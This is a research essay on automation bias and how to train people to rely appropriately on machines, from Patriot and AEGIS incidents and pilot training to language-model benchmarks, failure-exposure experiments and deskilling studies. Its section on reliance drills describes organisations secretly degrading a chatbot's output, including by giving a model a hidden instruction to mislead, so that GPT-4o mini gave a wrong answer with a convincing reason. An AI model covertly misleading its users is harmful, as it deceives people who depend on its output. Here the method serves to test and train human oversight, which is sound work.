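The American military provides something like a natural experiment on reliance. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are both air-defence systems that find aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and can fire without a human order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services taught people to use them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a ballistic missile. Critics later said the training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three airmen in a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In some of these incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and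 a person approved firing at a wrongly identified target without checking the identification. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators had already seen that some displays were incorrect.

The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

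These cases suggest that an organisation's rules and drills can lead people to rely too much or too little on machines, even when the machines do much the same thing. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, mainly because there are few cases, though I have less doubt about the direction of the effect.

Kahn and colleagues draw on only a handful of incidents, and the Army and Navy faced different threats. The Navy manual came out three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. A 2005 review blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its training.

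### From fixed manoeuvres to general competencies

Airlines used to test pilots on the same set of manoeuvres at every simulator check, such as handling an engine failure on take-off. Much of the list came from accidents involving early jets, and a pilot who performed each item correctly passed. This approach fitted the four conditions well because the instructor chose a known failure and marked the pilot against a known response.

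Training also leaves gaps. The Asiana pilot had recently finished his simulator training, but according to the NTSB's slides, the approaches he practised were unlike the one he flew at San Francisco. That was his first visual approach in a real 777 without the radio beam that guides the descent.

In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, published a manual on a different method, called evidence-based training. Airlines use accident reports and data from ordinary flights to choose the situations that crews practise. Instructors then grade general competencies, such as managing the automation, flying by hand, communicating, solving problems and handling workload. The manual also groups malfunctions by the demands they make on a crew, for example whether they need immediate action or take away instruments. Practising one malfunction should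 help a crew handle others in the same group, including some that nobody has thought of. Ong and colleagues describe the aim as developing skills rather than completing tasks.

Some of the accompanying routines are short enough to memorise. In material for a regional safety group, ICAO (2022) recommends one called CAMI, in which pilots confirm an input with each other, activate it, monitor the result and intervene if necessary. If the aircraft does something unexpected, the crew should reduce the automation, to manual flight if necessary, and restore it once the aircraft is on the right path. These routines require some independent sign that things are going wrong, such as an airspeed indicator that works even if the autothrottle fails, but they don't require a catalogue of failures.

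Accidents are now so rare that it is hard to tell whether the new method prevents them. A routine also helps only the crews that follow it. Asiana already required pilots to call out changes to the autopilot's settings, but the pilot didn't call out the mode he selected, and the instructor, who was probably busy with the flaps, missed it.

Evidence-based training in aviation also still depends on the four conditions. Instructors use a simulator that reproduces a certified aircraft, with limits and procedures from its manual.

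### Necessary, sufficient or only a target

The evidence is clearest against the claim that the four conditions are enough. Asiana's pilots had a certified autothrottle with one narrow function, yet they stopped monitoring their speed. Better manuals might have corrected the pilot's beliefs about the autothrottle, but the crew also failed to follow the rules they had for noticing trouble. The prescribing and engine-fire experiments also suggest that the conditions are not enough, though they used simulated tasks.

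It is much harder to say whether training could work without the four conditions. The best evidence that it suffers is the 737 MAX, whose pilots could not rehearse a failure that had been left off the list. One Lion Air crew landed safely without a description of that failure, but the checklist that saved them was a product of certification. No case here involves people learning to rely well on a machine that met none of the four, so whether the conditions are necessary remains untested.

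The modest claim fits the evidence best, with two changes. First, a list of failures helps set the target and also gives instructors material for practice, which is one way to build a habit. Second, published error rates can weaken the habit they are supposed to guide if users take a low rate as permission to stop checking.

The habit came mostly from practices that don't involve an error rate, such as callouts, flying by hand and the rule that a crew goes around when an approach is unstable at 500 feet. A callout would work the same way with a machine whose accuracy nobody had measured, if a second person was listening and could check it against something other than the machine.

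## Which of the four conditions does a general-purpose language model lack?

A chatbot used for staff work falls short of all four conditions, though it comes closer to some than to others. Nobody has approved it for a particular task, and the user sets a new scope with each request. Researchers have described the ways it tends to fail, but they can't predict which of an officer's requests will cause a failure. Many scores have been published, but almost all are for tasks other than the officer's.

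### No stated use

The sensitivity figure for mammogram software measures how well it does one task on one kind of patient. Testers can't measure a chatbot this way until someone decides what it is for. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", which doesn't specify a task. Even a report to Congress might summarise spending, justify a policy or forecast a threat, and testers would need a different set of cases for each.

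A single accuracy figure for the portal would not help much because it would depend on the mix of requests, just as the value of a flag on a mammogram depends on how many women in the clinic have cancer. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of summaries right and 60% of movement tables, which set out when each unit travels. A staff section that asks for four summaries to every movement table will get correct output 88% of the time, while a section with the opposite mix will get it 67% of the time.

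This gap comes more from how the Pentagon offers the model than from the model itself. A headquarters could choose one staff product, designate it as the stated use and build a test for it, as researchers have begun to do.

### Scope is whatever the user types

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that commanders ask about an AI system's scope, its data, and how its operators will understand the output before using it to support decisions. Their example of good scope is a tool that shows which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point. They worry about the all-purpose "battle buddy" in vendors' demonstrations, which identifies enemy units, looks up facts about countries, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to remotely piloted vehicles.

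They expect operators to use a general-purpose language model for untested jobs, partly because talking to it in ordinary language feels like talking to a colleague. A crew that continues an automatic landing in an 18-knot crosswind has exceeded a limit printed in the manual. Nothing on the screen marks the more important limit an officer crosses by moving from summarising an order to asking what the enemy will do next.

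The enemy question is different because of problems with the data. Weather forecasters have huge numbers of accurate measurements, taken in the same atmosphere they are predicting, yet their forecasts are reliable only for a week or so. Commanders often have poor data about their own units, the enemy hides its best capabilities, and some events that people want to predict, such as uprisings, have happened at most a few hundred times. A system can also fail when conditions change. For example, software that learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might do badly in Germany.

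Probasco and colleagues also recommend careful wording. Instead of reporting a 90% chance of an uprising, a tool could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same signs. An officer would then know what the 90% refers to and could ask whether the current case resembles the past ones.

Their evidence is mostly vendors' advertising and earlier research, and they measured no errors. The argument about scope concerns what people have tested, not how good the models are, so it holds for newer models too. The argument about data is weaker for much of staff work. When an officer asks a model to list the tasks in an uploaded order, the information it needs is in the order, so a shortage of data about past wars matters little.

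### Errors without an alert

Ong and colleagues compare language models with cockpit automation. Engineers designed cockpit systems with explicit failure modes, certified limits and standard alerts that can warn pilots when a system reaches those limits. Language models sometimes produce plausible text with no basis in fact, and readers may mistake its confident tone for authority. The reasons a model gives for an answer may also be invalid. Ong and colleagues regard it as an open question whether engineers can make generative AI stay within defined limits and communicate its uncertainty.

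The contrast is slightly overstated, because the Asiana crew had no alert that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed, only a changed word on a display, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But in both cases investigators could work out exactly what had triggered the behaviour, so a manual could then describe it and an instructor could reproduce it in a simulator.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the planning step that comes before any course of action. For each of ten fictional crises, every model received ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met only 62% of them.

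One scenario concerned an operation to protect Cuban civilians. A table in the papers named seven governments that had offered help or agreed to take in refugees. A brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cited the right paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who followed the citations would have found a real paragraph on the right subject, and would have noticed the missing names when he needed to know which embassies to call.

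About 60% of the requirements that models missed were absent from the briefs. Fewer than 2% of the misses involved incorrect or unsupported statements, though the sorting method left 28% unclassified. But the experts had also listed specific mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and a typical brief contained three to five of them.

These results are a better description of how language models fail than a general warning about "hallucinations", and a trainer could use them. But a pilot's list of failures also gives the cause of each one, the sign that it has happened and the right response. A trainee who knows that chatbots leave things out still doesn't know when they do, and the finished brief contains no sign of the omission.

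Scale AI, which ran the test, sells a planning tool called Donovan to the military, so it has an interest in showing that models need something added. A language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with four qualified planners about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. The planners wrote no briefs, so nobody knows whether a human staff would score 62% or 95%. The briefs were limited to 3,000 words, and most models scored higher without the limit, so some of the omissions came from choosing what to leave out.

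### Scores from other tasks

Published scores for language models are easy to find, but a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models with 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation rules and airport ground operations. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used 60 questions about the maps and orders in a military training scenario, and each model had to find the right files itself. Four models took both tests.

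| Model | Correct on 300 aviation questions | Correct on 60 questions about military maps and orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 22% |

The four models score within three points of one another on aviation, so those scores give an officer little basis for choosing between them. An officer who relied on them could have ended up with a model that answered 22% of the military questions correctly or one that answered 58% correctly.

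Even the 22% doesn't really measure what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do, because Palnitkar and colleagues allowed each model only ten steps per question to save money. Sonnet often used several of them to describe what it was going to do, and ran out before it had collected the evidence. The researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. The same model might have a very different error rate in a product that allowed 50 steps, so an officer would need figures for the product he uses as well as for the model inside it.

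Averages also hide differences within a subject. In the aviation test, models got about 23% of the questions on ground operations wrong and 53% of those on American regulations, although Brooker and Hughes think some of the 53% came from errors in the answer key.

### The same question on another day

An autopilot channel that fails at 800 feet in the simulator on Monday will fail the same way on Tuesday. Instructors can't count on this consistency from a chatbot. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning and put them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but for some models and tests, rewording changed whether the answer was right on more than 23% of questions.

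Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with one wording and 81 with another. It could be right on 69 with both wordings, on 11 with only the first and on 12 with only the second. The averages differ by one point, but 23 answers change between right and wrong.

A general-purpose language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Claude Opus 5 wrote three briefs on the Cuban scenario from identical papers and instructions, and one of the others named all seven governments. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 1,140 runs in which six models used software tools to complete 19 tasks. The models usually picked the same tools in the same order, but what they entered into them varied a good deal. A staff might see the same route planner used with a different start time. Work cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found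 that models made different decisions in a simulated crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as something to measure separately, since users can't tell whether a second attempt will give the same result.

Suppose a chatbot leaves a certain constraint out of its list in 30% of runs. In a class of 20, about six officers will get the faulty list, while the other 14 will get a good one and may not understand what the lesson was meant to teach.

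The variation has one use, which is that an officer can ask for the list three times and go back to the order if the answers differ. If the errors were independent, all three lists would omit the constraint about 3% of the time. Because the same model is reading the same order each time, the errors probably aren't independent, and the true figure is likely to be higher.

### The same chatbot after an update

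The supplier can also change the machine. When ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the change was public and users could see the new names. A new version of a model under the same product name would be harder to notice.

A newer version isn't always better at a particular job. On the aviation questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80%, GPT-5.1 scored 77%, GPT-5.4 scored 76% and GPT-5.5 scored 83%. With only 300 questions, the dip after GPT-5 could be due to chance. Even so, a trainer who had taught officers how far to rely on GPT-5 for such questions would have had no good reason to assume the lesson applied to its successors.

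Suppliers of online chatbots routinely change their models. The closest parallel in aviation is Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which the FAA's training staff learned of too late.

### The Army War College games

In late May 2025, war gamers at the US Army War College used Donovan in a week-long secret-level game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that it fell short in three ways.

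- **Calculation.** Asked for movement times, Donovan produced a likely-looking figure without doing the sum.
- **Geography.** It could not reason reliably about distance and terrain, which made its movement tables worse still.
- **Memory.** It did not recall earlier exchanges unless users managed this for it.

The contract paid for licences but not for further development, so the vendor could not fix these problems. One benefit was that Donovan stayed the same for the officers who had trained on it.

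Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, attribute the same three weaknesses to language models in general, based on the college's work with staff officers from a theater army, the Army headquarters for a whole region. They also describe a game on 18 July 2025, in which Donovan ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but seeing the failure did not persuade all of them, and one said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

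Wilcox and Metcalf argue that language models can't, by design, think of a possibility that nothing in front of them suggests. Their example is an exercise on 1 July 2025 about a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario and the students' papers didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the model Donovan raised it. One omission by one model can't support a claim about all of them, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Results from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest a difference of degree. Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, and 33% of those that appeared in no document and that a planner had to infer.

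GPT-4o is now an old model, so it matters whether its successors share the three weaknesses.

The finding on calculation is probably out of date for any product that lets the model run code or use a calculator, since the model then doesn't need to estimate sums. Officers still have to check that their product does this. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test arithmetic separately. Their closest result is for the section of the brief on forces and resources, which covers whether enough troops and supplies can arrive in time. Models met 41% of that section's requirements, but a brief can miss one without an arithmetic mistake.

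How well models reason about geography seems less settled. *WARBENCH*, published in March 2026, tested nine leading models on 136 historical scenarios and reports that their tactical reasoning broke down in complex terrain. Palnitkar and colleagues found similar trouble with maps, but they tested older models under the ten-step limit. Neither test covers the models released since, which may well do better.

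Language models' memory has improved in that they can now take in longer texts. A model can work only with the text that fits in its context window, and one group of Army planners described in Small Wars Journal chose a model with a window of a million tokens (a token is about four characters of English). The largest set of papers in the mission analysis test was about 243,000 characters, or roughly 60,000 tokens, and would fill about 6% of that window. Models given all the papers still left out many facts that the papers stated plainly. An officer can no longer blame most omissions on a document's length, and a summary may leave out parts of an order even when the officer uploads all of it.

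### What a chatbot offers that an autopilot doesn't

Language models have improved quickly. In the aviation test, the leading model's share of wrong answers fell from 34% for a version of GPT-4 released in January 2024 to 17% for GPT-5.5 in 2026. Brooker and Hughes estimate that aviation professionals get about 5% wrong, but that figure comes from an informal quiz at a conference. According to a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, AI helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply in a war game at the Army's staff college in November 2025.

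Users can also question a chatbot. An officer can ask which paragraph a task came from, what road speed it used to calculate a march time, or what would make the plan fail. The Asiana pilots could not ask the autothrottle why it wasn't holding their speed. Training designed for autopilots makes no use of this advantage.

How much it helps depends on what the answer lets the officer check. A paragraph number leads to text that somebody else wrote, while an explanation is only more output from the same model. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models made up justifications that fitted what users expected, and other research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. As the brief on Cuba illustrates, a correct citation shows where a statement came from but not what the model left out.

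Because the portal offers models from three suppliers, an officer can also put the same question to several models. Agreement between them is a reason for more confidence. Brooker and Hughes checked two aviation questions on which nearly every model disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong both times. But they also found questions that all 31 models got wrong, mostly about American regulations, so the officer should still open the regulation on a point that matters.

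### Why rarer errors make training harder

Suppose one chatbot makes a serious error in one task out of five, and a better one in one out of a hundred. Over 1,000 tasks, the first makes 200 serious errors and the second makes 10. If wary staff catch 80% of the first chatbot's errors, 40 get through. If staff trust the second completely and catch none of its errors, 10 get through, which is still fewer.

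That comparison assumes people keep using the chatbot for the same work. If the good results lead a headquarters to drop the second reader, or to let the chatbot draft the most important orders, the 10 remaining errors could do more damage than the 40.

Rarer errors also give trainees less to learn from. An officer who completes 20 exercises with the first chatbot will meet about four errors, and has only a 1% chance of meeting none. With the second, the chance of meeting none is about 82%, so most of the class would finish the course without seeing the chatbot make a mistake. The effect is much like that of the constant machines in Lyell and Coiera's review.

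Ong and colleagues describe the same trade-off in the cockpit. Automation helps on the great majority of flights, but pilots who have grown used to it may be slower to notice something odd and less ready to take over. The paper also sees early signs of this in medicine. It cites a study of doctors who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate fell by six percentage points once they had to work without it. If planners lose skill in the same way, the officer who finally meets an error will be less able to recognise it.

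Longer courses would not solve this, because a trainee would have to check about 500 pieces of work to see five errors from a chatbot that is wrong once in a hundred tasks. Instructors who want trainees to see such errors will have to find examples themselves and bring them to class.

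## Which training methods need a known machine, and which do not?

Training needs a known machine when it teaches facts about that machine, but not when it builds a habit for doing a task. For example, "This autopilot may land in a crosswind of up to 15 knots" is a fact that someone must establish before anyone can teach it, and it may stop being true when the maker changes the autopilot. An officer who learns to work out roughly how much fuel a convoy needs before reading anyone else's estimate can use that habit whether the estimate comes from a current chatbot, a later one or a lieutenant.

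*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly divides remedies for overreliance into those that get users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help users understand the system and how reliable it is.

A few methods only partly depend on knowing the machine. To stage a machine's errors in class, instructors need some knowledge of how it fails, but trainees may learn a general habit of checking for errors.

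| Method | What it needs | Does it carry over to a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning operating limits and modes | Tested limits, and modes that stay the same | Not at all, apart from the product's settings |
| Learning the error rate | A rate measured on the trainee's own task | Not at all until somebody measures one |
| Rehearsing listed failures | A list, and a way to reproduce each item | In part |
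| Meeting errors in training, including reliance drills | Sample errors, and trainees who could spot them | In part |
| Unaided practice | A task people can do without the machine | Whole |
| Forming one's own answer first | Enough skill for a rough answer | Whole |
| Checking claims against the source | A source the chatbot didn't write | In part |
| Giving a colleague the checking role | A second person with separate evidence | In part |
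| Stepping down to less automation | A simpler way to do the job, and a sign of trouble | In part |

### Limits, modes and error rates

Mode training teaches pilots what each autopilot mode does, how to tell which one is active and what makes it change. Chatbots have settings that somewhat resemble modes, such as a choice of model or permission to run code. An officer should learn them, but no setting shows which requests a chatbot handles well.

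Error rates seem easier to teach, since a trainee could watch a chatbot work for an hour and count its mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested something similar on 577 American adults. Each person watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams from written prompts and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a correct diagram.

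People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. To someone who cares only about average winnings, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that works half the time is worth 25. The bids should therefore have dropped by about 20 cents, but they dropped by only 6. The bidders had to write their own prompts, and doubts about their skill at it may explain some of the gap.

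The researchers also varied whether the tool failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. They expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more, but found no reliable difference. They cite earlier work in which people who had watched an AI system do one task often couldn't predict how it would do on another. So an officer who has watched a chatbot write ten good summaries has probably not learned much about how well it handles movement tables.

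### Teaching a list of failures

Language models have no list of known failures, so some researchers have tried to write one and teach it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why these attempts had disappointing results. They sorted test questions by topic and counted a topic as a failure pattern if the model got at least a third of the questions on it wrong.

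On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. At least four of the five warnings for GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have been out of date for GPT-4o, and even a complete list for GPT-4o would have left out 89% of its errors.

The researchers then taught 20 people, most of them language-technology doctoral students and their friends, descriptions of where GPT-3.5 Turbo was strong and weak. Before and after the lesson, each person decided whether to use the model for each of the same 20 exam questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting its failures. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied a description to questions it didn't fit.

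An earlier team, led by Hussein Mozannar, used the same kind of lesson and found that it did not help people working with the model answer more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues consider that an unfair measure, since someone may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. That is a fair point about measuring the lesson, but a headquarters needs the right answer, so a warning is much more useful to officers who can do the work another way.

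An instructor can teach broad tendencies without knowing which model the class will use next year. In the mission analysis test, for example, many different models left things out of summaries, even summaries of short documents. But in a series of experiments in Berlin, telling people about a tendency proved to be a weak form of training.

### Meeting failures in training

Failure-exposure training lets people experience the machine's errors instead of only hearing that errors happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested it on 24 engineering students, excluding one for not following the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows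 and graphs. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could use the clicks to measure how much the students checked.

On the first day, all the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they learned to use the aid and were warned that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for one group, but for the other it raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave the students feedback on which faults they had detected.

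Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. It gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and it named the wrong fault for the fourteenth.

| What the aid did | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no alarm for the first time | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
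| Gave no alarm for the second time | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Named the wrong fault | About three-quarters followed the advice | About three-quarters followed the advice |

Experiencing the failure made a large difference to omission errors. The groups were small (the first row is consistent with 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The warned students caught up after the aid had failed just once, which taught them what the warning had not. Outside a simulator, though, such a failure can do serious harm.

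The training did not reduce commission errors. Students who had experienced missed alarms clicked on more readings while the aid was silent, 19 a minute compared with 14 for the other group. Once the aid reported a fault, both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in the same laboratory that used the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when the aid was silent. The researchers conclude that training must include failures of each function the machine performs.

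In a later experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant and were tested a week later. During training, the automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others and gave wrong diagnoses to the rest. In the test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the wrong diagnosis. Like the two experiments in Berlin, this one showed that experiencing one kind of failure prepares people poorly for another.

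Experiencing an early failure can strongly protect people against later failures of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students in a version of the spacecraft simulator. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the final wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had experienced the early failure slowly regained trust in the aid but still looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for those who had not.

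Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice at the end, six had not looked at all the readings they needed. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly say afterwards what they had seen. The last knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. So an officer can open every paragraph that a chatbot cites and still miss a contradiction, and a supervisor who only counts clicks would not notice.

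Some researchers doubt that training can stop people from relying too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Lehle and Kaesmayr argue that people grow less vigilant because a machine is reliable, and that training cannot fix this structural problem. They want procedures to define in advance where a person has authority, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing an error in time.

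The Berlin results are consistent with the claim that training does not "prevent" such errors, since almost a fifth of the trained students still overlooked the missing alarms. They also do little to weaken Lehle and Kaesmayr's argument. In the 2008 test, the aid failed on 3 faults out of 14 in under two hours. An officer whose chatbot makes one serious error in 100 tasks may go for weeks without a reminder to check it, and none of these experiments measured checking after weeks of good service.

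Failure-exposure training carries over to chatbots only in part. The students could do the whole job by hand and had gauges that worked independently of the aid, which staff officers often lack. The aid also had only two main functions, so an instructor needed to demonstrate only two kinds of failure, whereas a chatbot may summarise, calculate, invent and recommend within ten minutes. If protection is as specific to the failures practised as it was in the simulator, officers trained to spot missing constraints would still be exposed to wrong march times.

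People may generalise more with a chatbot, because all its answers appear in the same box and in the same confident prose, but none of these experiments used one. Until someone tests this, it is safer to stage several kinds of error: a constraint missing from a list, a wrong travel time, a control measure that the original order doesn't contain, and a recommendation that rests on an unstated assumption.

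### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a five-step method for staging such errors. An organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user notices. The nearest existing practice is companies sending fake scam emails to their own staff.

1. **Choose the error.** The investigator picks a mistake that isn't obvious but matters, and that makes the output worse than what the user would have produced alone. If nobody knows how bad an error must be to cross that line, the investigator can use several, from mild to glaring.
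2. **Weigh the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work gives the truest picture of behaviour. A drill in a training environment is safer and less realistic. For nuclear command and control, the researchers accept only the training environment.
3. **Run the drill.** The investigator edits the output by hand or gives the model a hidden instruction to mislead. With such an instruction, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer and a convincing reason to a question about heart sounds that it usually answers correctly. Users who report the error pass. The investigator stops and flags those who act on it.
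4. **Look for harm.** The investigator makes sure that no false information has escaped into real work, and debriefs the users.
5. **Correct the reliance.** A user who fails gets a warning, and one who keeps failing takes a course. If many people fail, the organisation changes its procedures or, in the extreme, removes the AI system.

Their medical example is an assistant that drafts doctors' emails to patients. It would insert a small but important medical error in about one email in a thousand, and the system would block sending during the drill. A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day would get a drill about once every 50 working days.

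Hunter and colleagues propose drills for military operators who watch for hostile activity. The drills would take place only in training, and each would last a long time to imitate sustained watchkeeping. The errors would range from slightly overemphasizing a harmless signal to mistakes that could kill people.

Planting errors is practical. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which researchers inserted plausible false information into a chatbot's answers for three tasks. Participants also had a search engine, and the researchers measured how much of the false information ended up in their final work.

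In a drill, an instructor can save one faulty chatbot answer and give it to the whole class, so she doesn't have to wait for a rare error or hope that it will appear on every trainee's screen. A class would otherwise have trouble noticing omissions, but they are the easiest errors to stage, because she only has to delete a line from a good list.

Tests with planted errors have drawbacks. Staff may become anxious if they know a colleague could be tricking them at any moment, and some may switch to a chatbot that the organisation doesn't monitor. Others may start rejecting good output, so the instructor should mix correct answers with the faulty ones and count wrongful rejections as failures too.

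A single drill is also a poor test of one person. An officer who catches half of all errors has an even chance of passing it. After five drills, that officer has only a 3% chance of a perfect record, but an officer who catches 90% of errors still has a 41% chance of failing at least once. The results are more informative about a whole staff section than about anyone in it, and a commander who used them in performance reports would often punish officers for bad luck.

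The drill relies on a definition from Hunter and colleagues, who call a user over-reliant if he follows AI advice on a problem that he would have solved better alone. By this definition, a logistics officer who accepts a faulty summary of a legal agreement may not be over-reliant, because he might have done worse himself, but the plan would still be wrong. To interpret a failed drill, the investigator therefore needs to know what the officer can do unaided.

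Drills also require a list of errors, and whoever chooses the errors will tend to choose familiar ones. Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work alone, one with AI advice, and one with the same advice plus one or two drills and feedback. They give no results, so the case for drills is based on the simulator experiments and on analogy.

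### Practice without the machine

Most of the remaining methods assume that people can do the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice because the machine normally does the work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids they compared.

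The best-known medical evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced detection software. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it.

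This evidence is tentative because the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, a changing mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

A Norwegian trial (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

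| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69. The Norwegian figures are hard to reconcile with a loss that large, but a smaller loss would fit both studies. The two teams also measured different outcomes, and the Norwegian doctors knew that they were in a trial.

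The inexperienced doctors were better at finding polyps with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept no significant gain once it was removed.

This evidence justifies some unaided practice for staff as a precaution, but it doesn't establish how much. Ong and colleagues recommend a minimum amount for doctors, modeled on pilots who fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI to test whether people can still cope, and perhaps keeping AI from trainees until they have basic competence. All of these methods apply fully to chatbots, because practice with the chatbot switched off doesn't depend on which chatbot it is.

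Checking for lost skill requires a way to measure performance. Polish and Norwegian researchers could look for it because hospitals count the polyps doctors find. A headquarters can compare its fuel estimates with the fuel its convoys burned, but it has no similar measure for courses of action.

### Habits for checking an answer

Forming one's own answer first means committing to a rough answer before looking at the machine's, as radiologists did with the first mammogram software. Psychologists call prompts that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing", and Hunter and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues reporting that such prompts can reduce overreliance on AI. People can use this method without knowing anything about the machine. It is also one of the few defences against omissions, since an officer who has written down six constraints from memory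 will notice if the chatbot's list lacks one of them.

When the officer and the chatbot disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The officer usually needs to check the source to find the correct answer.

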